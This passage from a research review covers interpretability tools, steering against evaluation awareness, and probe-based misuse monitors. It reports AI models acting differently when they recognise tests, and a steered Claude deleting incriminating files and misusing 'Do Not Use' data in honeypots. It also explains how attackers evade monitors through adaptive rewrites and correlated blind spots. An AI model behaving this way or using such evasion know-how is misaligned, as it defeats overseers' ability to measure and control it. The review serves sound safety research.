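The tools also had clear successes. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits with SAE features and in 1 of 16 without them. It detected the bias in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two methods that don't read activations.

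Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might close some of the gap. But it can't help if the tool's output lacks the information needed to answer the question.

### From real prompts to measured edits

All the games so far use planted behaviours. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models and tested whether the same kinds of tool help to explain it. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or both, so they knew the tools well and had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

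The CHIVE system has four steps. First, it collects 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study. Most of the prompts are real user conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question to test whether a response shows it. Next, an agent edits the prompt in different ways, collects 30 new responses for each edit and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

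In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

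Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim was labelled true. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

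The test measures whether a tool helps another model judge these claims. Claude Opus 4.8, the predictor, read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also query a tool up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or change activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors. The table shows AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

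| What the predictor used | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini perform clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Making more tool calls or reading more tokens didn't help. The researchers also had a newer model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help either.

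### Why the tools added nothing

The predictors did use the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Over four-fifths of these changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

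In one of the harmful cases, the user gave Gemma a task about the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up one called "xqc". Gemma was copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, the only place it appeared in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers. With the transcript alone, the predictor gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would matter. After reading the descriptions, it lowered this to 0.32, which made its prediction worse.

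In a more successful case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would stop doing this if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was representing MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that the addition would not help.

A correct answer depends on whether a feature of the prompt causes the behaviour. The tools usually described the feature and the behaviour but not the causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of them, or 0.6%. Reading every token instead of those the predictor had chosen raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones,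 but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding them to the transcript-based predictions raised AUC by 0.001.

This also suggests why the same kinds of tool do well in auditing games. If researchers have trained a model to give clues about a secret word without revealing it, an investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. That concept is probably the secret. But when Gemma misreads a function, the words "max" and "min" are already in the prompt and the wrong range is already in the answer, so the investigator learns nothing new from a tool that reports them.

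The experiment doesn't show whether activations lack the causal information or whether current tools fail to extract it. The best possible score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without testing them. The researchers kept only behaviours with a clear cause that a simple edit could test, though the tools did no better on the unfiltered claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the purpose of these tools is to suggest hypotheses, which investigators then test by other means, and they give four examples. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the autoencoder pointed to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each of the four behaviours to older Claude models without mentioning the cause. The models' first three guesses included the correct cause at least 60%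 of the time, and usually much more often. This weakens the claim that investigators needed the tool to think of these explanations, although there were only four cases, and people who already knew the causes may have hinted at them in the descriptions.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned each of two Qwen models on CHIVE's claims about that model, and both came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 on new cases. But a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so the training doesn't seem to give a model access to its own internal workings.

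A developer doesn't need any of these methods for behaviour like this, because a full CHIVE investigation measures the effect directly and costs about $1 to $2. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, but in those cases nobody can check their answers this way.

### Claims in system cards

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another) as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic applies interpretability in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model had noticed a test without mentioning it, was reasoning about how it would be graded, or had negative emotions that it didn't express. They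 add that Anthropic hedges most of these examples.

The Decoder's article *AI safety tests have a new problem* makes the stronger claim that audits with natural-language autoencoders show models often think far more than they express in their written reasoning. That claim is about what the activations contain, which is not what CHIVE tested.

In a post published with their paper in August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues argue that their result doesn't invalidate Anthropic's use of the tools in system cards, for several reasons. Most behaviours in their test were simple, such as coding mistakes, while system cards deal with more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Investigators can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the test. And system cards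 often describe what a model believed, without predicting what it would have done otherwise.

The argument about sophisticated behaviour is plausible but untested, and the researchers concede that failing on simple, checkable causes isn't encouraging for harder ones. Concentrating on striking outputs is also risky, because an investigator who reads thousands of descriptions will probably find a few that fit a suspicion by chance.

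Claims about a model's beliefs can also be hard to separate from predictions about its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues quote one system card's claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, and the tools they tested failed to support causal claims of this kind. According to another card, a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". If investigators took the reading behind this claim after the model had acted, it may reflect the model's memory of a deception rather than an intention to deceive.

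Most such case studies also don't report what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much the tool contributed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed, and treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They say investigators would ideally test such claims by changing the prompt or the activations and observing what the model does, although it is often hard to design a change that isolates the suspected cause.

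## Steering vectors and models that recognise a test

Changing a model's activations and observing its behaviour is a stronger test of a causal claim than reading a description of the activations. Developers already use this method to check whether a model behaves well in a test because it has recognised the test. They change the activations with steering vectors, so their conclusions depend on how reliably steering works.

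Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a vector for test recognition from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggests real use ("You are talking to a real user") and the other suggests a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator"). At a given layer, the vector is the average difference between the two activations at the last token, scaled to length 1:

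$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(x_i^{\text{real}}) - h(x_i^{\text{test}})\right), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

During generation, each steered activation becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \hat{v}$$

where $m$ is the average length of an activation at that layer. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards real use and a negative one towards a test.

With this scaling, if $\hat{v}$ is at right angles to an activation of average length, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 turns the activation by 11 degrees and an $\alpha$ of 1 turns it by 45 degrees. A typing error also turned the activation at one token by about 45 degrees, but that disturbance faded within ten tokens, whereas steering usually adds the vector at every token.

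### How often steering fails

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors made from contrasting prompts on inputs unlike those used to build them. According to *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), Tan's team found that some concepts could not be steered at all. *Steering off Course* then examined three other steering methods in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

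Two of these methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. To make a function vector, researchers average the output of each selected attention head over prompts that contain ten examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and then sum the averages. They add this vector to the activation for a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation for a prompt without them. The table shows how many combinations of model and task recovered a given share of the model's five-example accuracy.

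| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors recovered less than half the accuracy in 24% of combinations. These figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues took the highest score from a wide search over settings. The best layer also varied between models and tasks, so a developer couldn't copy the settings from one model to another.

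The third method, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of late and early layers to make answers more factual. The original tests covered only the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised accuracy in two of ten models, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. The largest drop was from 44% to 39%, in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

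None of these methods is the same as steering with a vector for test recognition, so a developer can't use the percentages to estimate how often such steering will fail. But they are a good reason not to assume that a vector that worked on one model will work on its successor.

### What test recognition does to a measurement

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests, and misbehaves at rate $b_{\text{test}}$ when it recognises a test and $b_{\text{real}}$ when it doesn't. The rate that researchers measure is

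$$r\, b_{\text{test}} + (1-r)\, b_{\text{real}}$$

If the model recognises 95% of tests, never misbehaves when it does, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, researchers will measure a rate of 0.5%. The rate in real use could be twenty times as high. Running more prompts of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the rate in tests.

The problem also affects interpretability tools, because researchers validate most of them on staged examples. A deception probe trained on such examples may learn what deception looks like when the model also represents the situation as fake. If that representation is absent in real use, the probe's scores may change.

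Researchers usually estimate test recognition by having another model read the tested model's reasoning and count explicit mentions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this count can be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but when the institute asked the models after the interaction, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The second measure is also imperfect, because the question itself may suggest to the model that it was being tested.

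In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic declines to report full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model's output had often identified them as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

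Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an attempt to correct for the problem. The model had done extremely well on tests of misbehaviour and had also often remarked that it was being tested.

Anthropic first looked inside the model for signs that it recognised tests. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from partway through training, then compared how active the SAE's features were in an early version and the final model. On tests of misbehaviour, several features related to fakery were among those whose activity had increased most, including ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". The increase appeared even when the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so it can't just reflect the model's own remarks about testing.

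The researchers then assembled 14 vectors. Four were SAE features from this comparison, and six were other SAE features, such as one for living in a simulation or a dream. Each of the last four came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against each vector at every token and repeated the tests.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, most effective vector | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
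|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

A honeypot is a scenario that gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and finds that an upcoming compliance scan may expose its own misconduct. It can delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window when nothing is logged. The unsteered model refused to delete evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "undergoing testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

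Every vector reduced explicit mentions of testing in the honeypots, but most either didn't raise misbehaviour or raised it only to between 1% and 5%, where 1% is a single response. The controls make the results for the more effective vectors harder to dismiss. As controls, Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features of the same length, which reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour. That is none in 1,000 responses if each ran on all 100 prompts. The controls are a weaker check on the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic didn't standardise those vectors' lengths.

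In longer automated audits, the SAE feature for fake content and the vector from the pair contrasting fiction with reality increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, well beyond the effect of random features. When steered against the fake-content feature, the model trained a classifier on private user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that it was violating the policy. Anthropic found that the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles.

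Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. It sampled 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that didn't mention a test, the four original features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. So they account for little of the ordinary variation in behaviour, even if steering strongly with them has a clear effect.

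In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites the experiment as a success for very simple methods. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's did something useful that years of ambitious reverse engineering had not. He also says the steered model no longer thought it was in an evaluation, which goes further than the evidence. Anthropic measured how often the model mentioned a test and how it behaved, and neither measure directly shows what the model still recognised.

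### Later Claude models

Steering had a weaker effect on the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering the model reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua notes that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling its honeypot tests but stopped doing so for Opus 4.5. His tentative guess is that Opus 4.5's good behaviour depended less on recognising that it was being tested.

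Hua would have preferred to steer more strongly, across several layers, until the model never mentioned a test. A commenter on his post objected that the vector may partly represent a tendency to mention tests, so suppressing it could leave a model that still recognises tests but doesn't mention them. Hua replied that steering should reduce both recognition and mention when the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model mentioning a test.

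Anthropic kept using the method in 2026. The contents of its February card list steered versions of its behavioural audits and of tests for deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge, and an attempt to estimate how much the model recognises tests without saying so. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the main result, which is that steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful operator instructions and had limited effects elsewhere.

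Anthropic offered two explanations for this. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its tests suggest. Or checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also do so with a real attacker, and steering would have removed a working defence. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be hard to test which is right. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card describe a similar pattern, with more cooperation with misuse and limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

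In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned being tested significantly more than those of earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour were modest so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

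### A model that marks the tests it recognises

With a commercial model, nobody can check whether steering stopped the model from recognising a test or only from mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to make this easier to check. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the organism to keep adding the symbol but not to discuss testing in its reasoning. They then used the symbol as a label for whether the organism believed each prompt was a test.

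The researchers tried to change the organism's judgement in two ways. They either added a sentence to the system prompt or steered at six layers with a vector computed from the same 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Prompts | No change | Told "not an evaluation" | Told "deployment" | Steered towards deployment | Told "evaluation" | Steered towards evaluation |
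|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 98.3% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 94.3% | 40.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 0.5% | 97.9% | 79.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that prompts worked better than vectors. That is clearly true of the sentence telling the organism it was not being evaluated, which brought the symbol below 1% on every dataset. The sentence telling it that it was deployed had a much smaller effect. On all 14 datasets in this comparison, that sentence reduced the symbol less than steering towards deployment did. Donnelly and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time, so the sentence doesn't contradict what the organism infers from the question.

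The success of "not an evaluation" may also be less useful than it looks. The model organism had learned a rule about being evaluated, and the sentence negates that rule's condition in nearly the same words. The organism could be following an instruction without having changed its assessment of whether it is being tested. A commercial model that does not accept its tester's statements as true might treat the same sentence as further evidence of a test.

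The most effective steering vector was no better than chance at detection. When the researchers used it as a probe just before the organism began to reason, its median AUC across four datasets was 0.485. The best of their ten probes reached 0.661, the best Jacobian lens readout 0.717 and the best activation oracle readout 0.632. None was reliable on all four datasets. The researchers had built all these tools on the original Qwen model, so a change in the activations during the organism's training may have contributed to the poor results.

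The organism is also an imperfect stand-in for a model in a honeypot. Its symbol appeared with the format of exam questions much more than with suspicious intent. In scenarios where a model acts as an agent, which matter most in alignment tests, the symbol rarely appeared even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. Steering worked better on an earlier organism, which Hua and colleagues trained to write Python code differently in tests, and the vector made it behave as if deployed.

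### Representation, mention and control in Olmo 3

Heidari and colleagues found a similar separation between detecting test recognition and changing it in models not trained to hide anything. They used their vector as a probe on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At its best layer, the probe distinguished benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. The prompts and conversations also differ in topic and style, which may explain part of this result.

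They then had GPT-5.4 score how clearly each model's answers showed awareness of a test, from 0 for none to 3 for a change of strategy. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted mentions as well or better.

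Steering towards the test side nevertheless raised the average score in most of the four models steered, by as much as 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B. Steering the other way showed little, because the scores were already close to zero.

The researchers could follow this through training in the Olmo 3 models because the developer publishes intermediate versions. The table shows the share of answers with any sign of awareness.

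| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The internal direction was already present in the base models. Fine-tuning on example answers sharpened and rotated it, after which it hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages. Mentions nevertheless kept rising in the larger model. The smaller model responded more strongly to steering after each stage. The larger model responded most strongly in its base version and less after fine-tuning, then partly recovered in the reasoning version. These results do not fit Heidari and colleagues' description of a stronger response at each stage as the general pattern.

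An auditor who measured only one of these would therefore judge the same training run differently from an auditor who measured another.

### What a steered test can show

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the activation already contains. Suppose that real conversations average 0 along a test-recognition direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and that tests average 4. Subtracting 4 moves the average test to 0, matching the average real conversation. But a test prompt that started at 1 ends up at −3, lower than almost any real conversation. The model then has to process an activation that may never have occurred during training.

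One alternative is to set the component along the direction to its average in real use, $\mu$:

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}\cdot h - \mu)\,\hat{v}$$

This avoids overshooting, but the resulting activation can still be abnormal. It now combines a signal that everything is real with an unchanged representation of an implausible company that has a convenient gap in its logging.

Steering at high strengths does obvious damage. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings, and Heidari and colleagues excluded these from their averages. Anthropic also excluded garbled responses, and chose its steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect without serious degradation. Milder damage is harder to detect. Anthropic noticed that the steered model that deleted the files didn't reason about doing so, unlike unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios. It acknowledges that steering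 may have impaired the model's reasoning, or pushed it into taking every available action without considering the ethics.

Random vectors help rule this out, but a random SAE feature may disturb a model less than one relevant to the scenario. A better control would use features that are just as active in the scenario but unrelated to testing, such as those for business emails. Anthropic also can't rule out that its vectors mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, though it considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs contain no references to good or bad conduct.

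An increase in misbehaviour that survives such controls is good evidence that the unsteered score was partly a product of the test, but it doesn't measure how often the model will misbehave in use. The 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5 depends on the vector, the steering strength and the scenarios, and the real figure could be higher or lower. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the steered model did no worse than older Claude models, but it didn't steer the older models for this comparison. It expects test recognition to affect their behaviour too, so their scores may make them look better behaved than they are.

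A steered test that finds no increase in misbehaviour is harder to interpret, because the result is the same whether the model is well behaved or the vector failed to remove recognition. In Donnelly and colleagues' organism, steering towards deployment left the symbol on 91% of MMLU answers. If the organism had given safe refusals instead of the symbol, an auditor would have seen it keep refusing and might have wrongly concluded that the refusals did not depend on being tested. An auditor can detect this mistake in the organism because it has a label, which a commercial model lacks.

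Anthropic doesn't treat steering as a substitute for realistic tests. It writes in the Sonnet 4.5 card that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived scenarios would probably not be enough for confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

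## Deployed probes facing users who try to evade them

Some users of a deployed model want answers that its misuse monitor is meant to block. They can keep changing a prompt until it gets past the monitor, so the harmful prompts that the monitor receives depend on which ones it misses. The changes in data discussed earlier, from typing errors to new datasets, did not depend on what the monitor missed.

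### Why test accuracy puts no limit on the loss

Let $m(x)$ be the chance that a monitor misses the harmful prompt $x$, and let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be that prompt's share of the harmful prompts in the test set and in real use. If no prompt is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the test, then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,m(x) \;\le\; k \sum_x p(x)\,m(x)$$

A monitor that misses 1% of prompts in the test would miss at most 5% in use if $k$ were 5. Ordinary distribution shift can break this guarantee, because a new source may bring prompts that the test set did not contain. But nobody chose these prompts to evade the monitor, and a developer can collect a sample of them, measure the new miss rate and retrain.

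A user trying to evade the monitor concentrates $q$ entirely on prompts where $m$ is close to 1. Then $k$ is unbounded, and the miss rate for that user can approach 100% regardless of the test result. Retraining helps only until the user finds other prompts that evade the monitor, which makes the developer's sample out of date.

A good test score still has some value, since a monitor with fewer blind spots usually takes longer to evade. But the developer has to let people try to evade the monitor to learn how much longer it takes.

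### Gemini's probe on plain, known and adaptive attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes for Gemini on plain attacks, publicly known jailbreaks and what they call adaptive red-team prompts. They made the adaptive prompts by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the plain attacks. Another model checked that the answers were still harmful, so that turning an attack into an innocent question didn't count as a success. The table shows the share of each kind of attack that each of four classifiers missed, and the share of harmless security questions that it flagged.

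| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive prompts missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Same probe, taking single-token maxima in use | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |

The selected probe did better on publicly known jailbreaks than on plain requests, perhaps because many of these jailbreaks contain odd text that makes a prompt look more suspicious. Its miss rate on adaptive prompts was nearly 18 times as high as on the public jailbreaks, so a developer who tested only on the public ones would have overestimated its robustness. The rates for plain and adaptive attacks are all multiples of 1/431, so they probably come from the same 431 requests, of which the probe missed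 37 before they were rewritten and 183 after.

The label "adaptive" overstates how much these prompts were adapted, since the rewriting model had one attempt at each and got no feedback. The researchers had also tried giving it feedback over several rounds, but they dropped this because it worked no better than the same number of fresh attempts. The 42.46% therefore applies to an attacker who tries only once and doesn't use a refusal to improve the prompt.

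Classifiers that read text have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a third of the adaptive prompts, although it had written them, and flagged the same number of harmless security questions as the selected probe. Flash missed about half as many adaptive prompts as the probe but flagged twice as many harmless questions. The version of the probe that takes maxima over single tokens also flagged twice as many harmless questions, and it came close to Flash on the adaptive prompts. The researchers did not select that version because its results were less certain.

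Part of the gap between 21% and 42% therefore comes from how readily each classifier flags a prompt. When the researchers gave missed attacks less weight when choosing the threshold, the selected probe missed 69.61% of adaptive prompts, while the false-alarm rate on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%. Another probe missed only 3.94% of adaptive prompts but flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security.

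Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who found that people could bypass most existing defences if they knew how those defences worked. That work also suggests that preventing this may be impossible. Kramár and colleagues see their probes as a supplement to other measures, including some that deal with users rather than single prompts.

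### Anthropic's probe on Claude Sonnet 4

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of deployed probes, because Anthropic paid people to attack the finished system. The system blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used one language model to check prompts and another to check answers, and attackers exploited the separation. The new version checks each answer together with its prompt while Claude is still writing.

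The researchers first studied a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that reads the activations of every layer at each token. If $z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which needs less memory.

The system stops an answer as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so an isolated spike could cause a false alarm. Averaging the scores prevents this, as does the rolling window in Gemini's probe. If the noise at each token were independent, averaging 16 tokens would cut its standard deviation to a quarter, and the operator could lower the threshold without refusing more harmless requests. The gain is probably smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens have similar activations.

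The labels cause another difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with a paragraph of ordinary chemistry. Standard training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

A token with a smoothed score of +3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange brings a large one.

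To compare classifiers fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They then ran the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by people whose work had never entered the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It beat a small language model trained for the task and nearly matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of attacks the probe missed, and using both worked best. Averaging over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens made the results worse, as did reading fewer layers.

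Although the probe and the language models had equal refusal rates on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so more of its errors would affect chemists and biologists. The attacks were also a fixed collection written against other defences. Like Gemini's known jailbreaks, they weren't chosen for their ability to evade the probe being tested.

### Independent errors and what an attacker does to them

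Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining two language-model classifiers helped only modestly, even though it took more compute. To explain the difference, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the attacks. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier tended to miss different attacks, because their rankings were less similar than those of the two language-model classifiers. The researchers tuned each combination's weights on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

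Suppose that two monitors each miss a share $m$ of attacks, that their misses have correlation $\rho$, and that an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The share that succeeds is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m$ at 10%, the correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both miss | Average number of random attempts before one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
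| 0.3 | 3.7% | 27 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 16 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10 |

These correlations describe a collection of attacks, but an attacker doesn't have to draw from it at random. If two independent monitors each miss 1,000 of 10,000 attacks, about 100 will get past both. A user who finds what those 100 have in common and sends only attacks like them will succeed nearly every time, even though neither monitor has changed.

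Independence still raises the average number of random attempts in the table from 10 to 100, and each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the account. An attacker who learns from failures would need fewer attempts, so these figures can't be used to estimate how long it would take to evade a real system.

The order of the monitors matters too. Anthropic's final system is a cascade like Gemini's, so the language model never receives an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that two stages sometimes did better than the stronger classifier alone. They attributed this to the stages making uncorrelated errors, which let the first stage screen out many of the second's false alarms. They warned that the advantage might disappear if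 attackers could reliably avoid triggering the first stage.

Anthropic reduces this risk by setting a low threshold for the probe to flag an exchange. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model for a second check, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

For exchanges that get a second look, the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

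If a system weights the probe's score by 0.55 and the language model's by 0.45, scores of −2 from the probe and +3 from the language model average to 0.25. If the probe gives −4 instead, the average is −0.85, and a system with a threshold of 0 would let the answer through even though the language model's score was well above it. Averaging can correct one monitor's errors, but a large error in one monitor can also override a correct score from the other.

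### Paid attackers and the finished system

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get the protected model to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An attack that does this for all eight counts as a universal jailbreak. They compared four systems:

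| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
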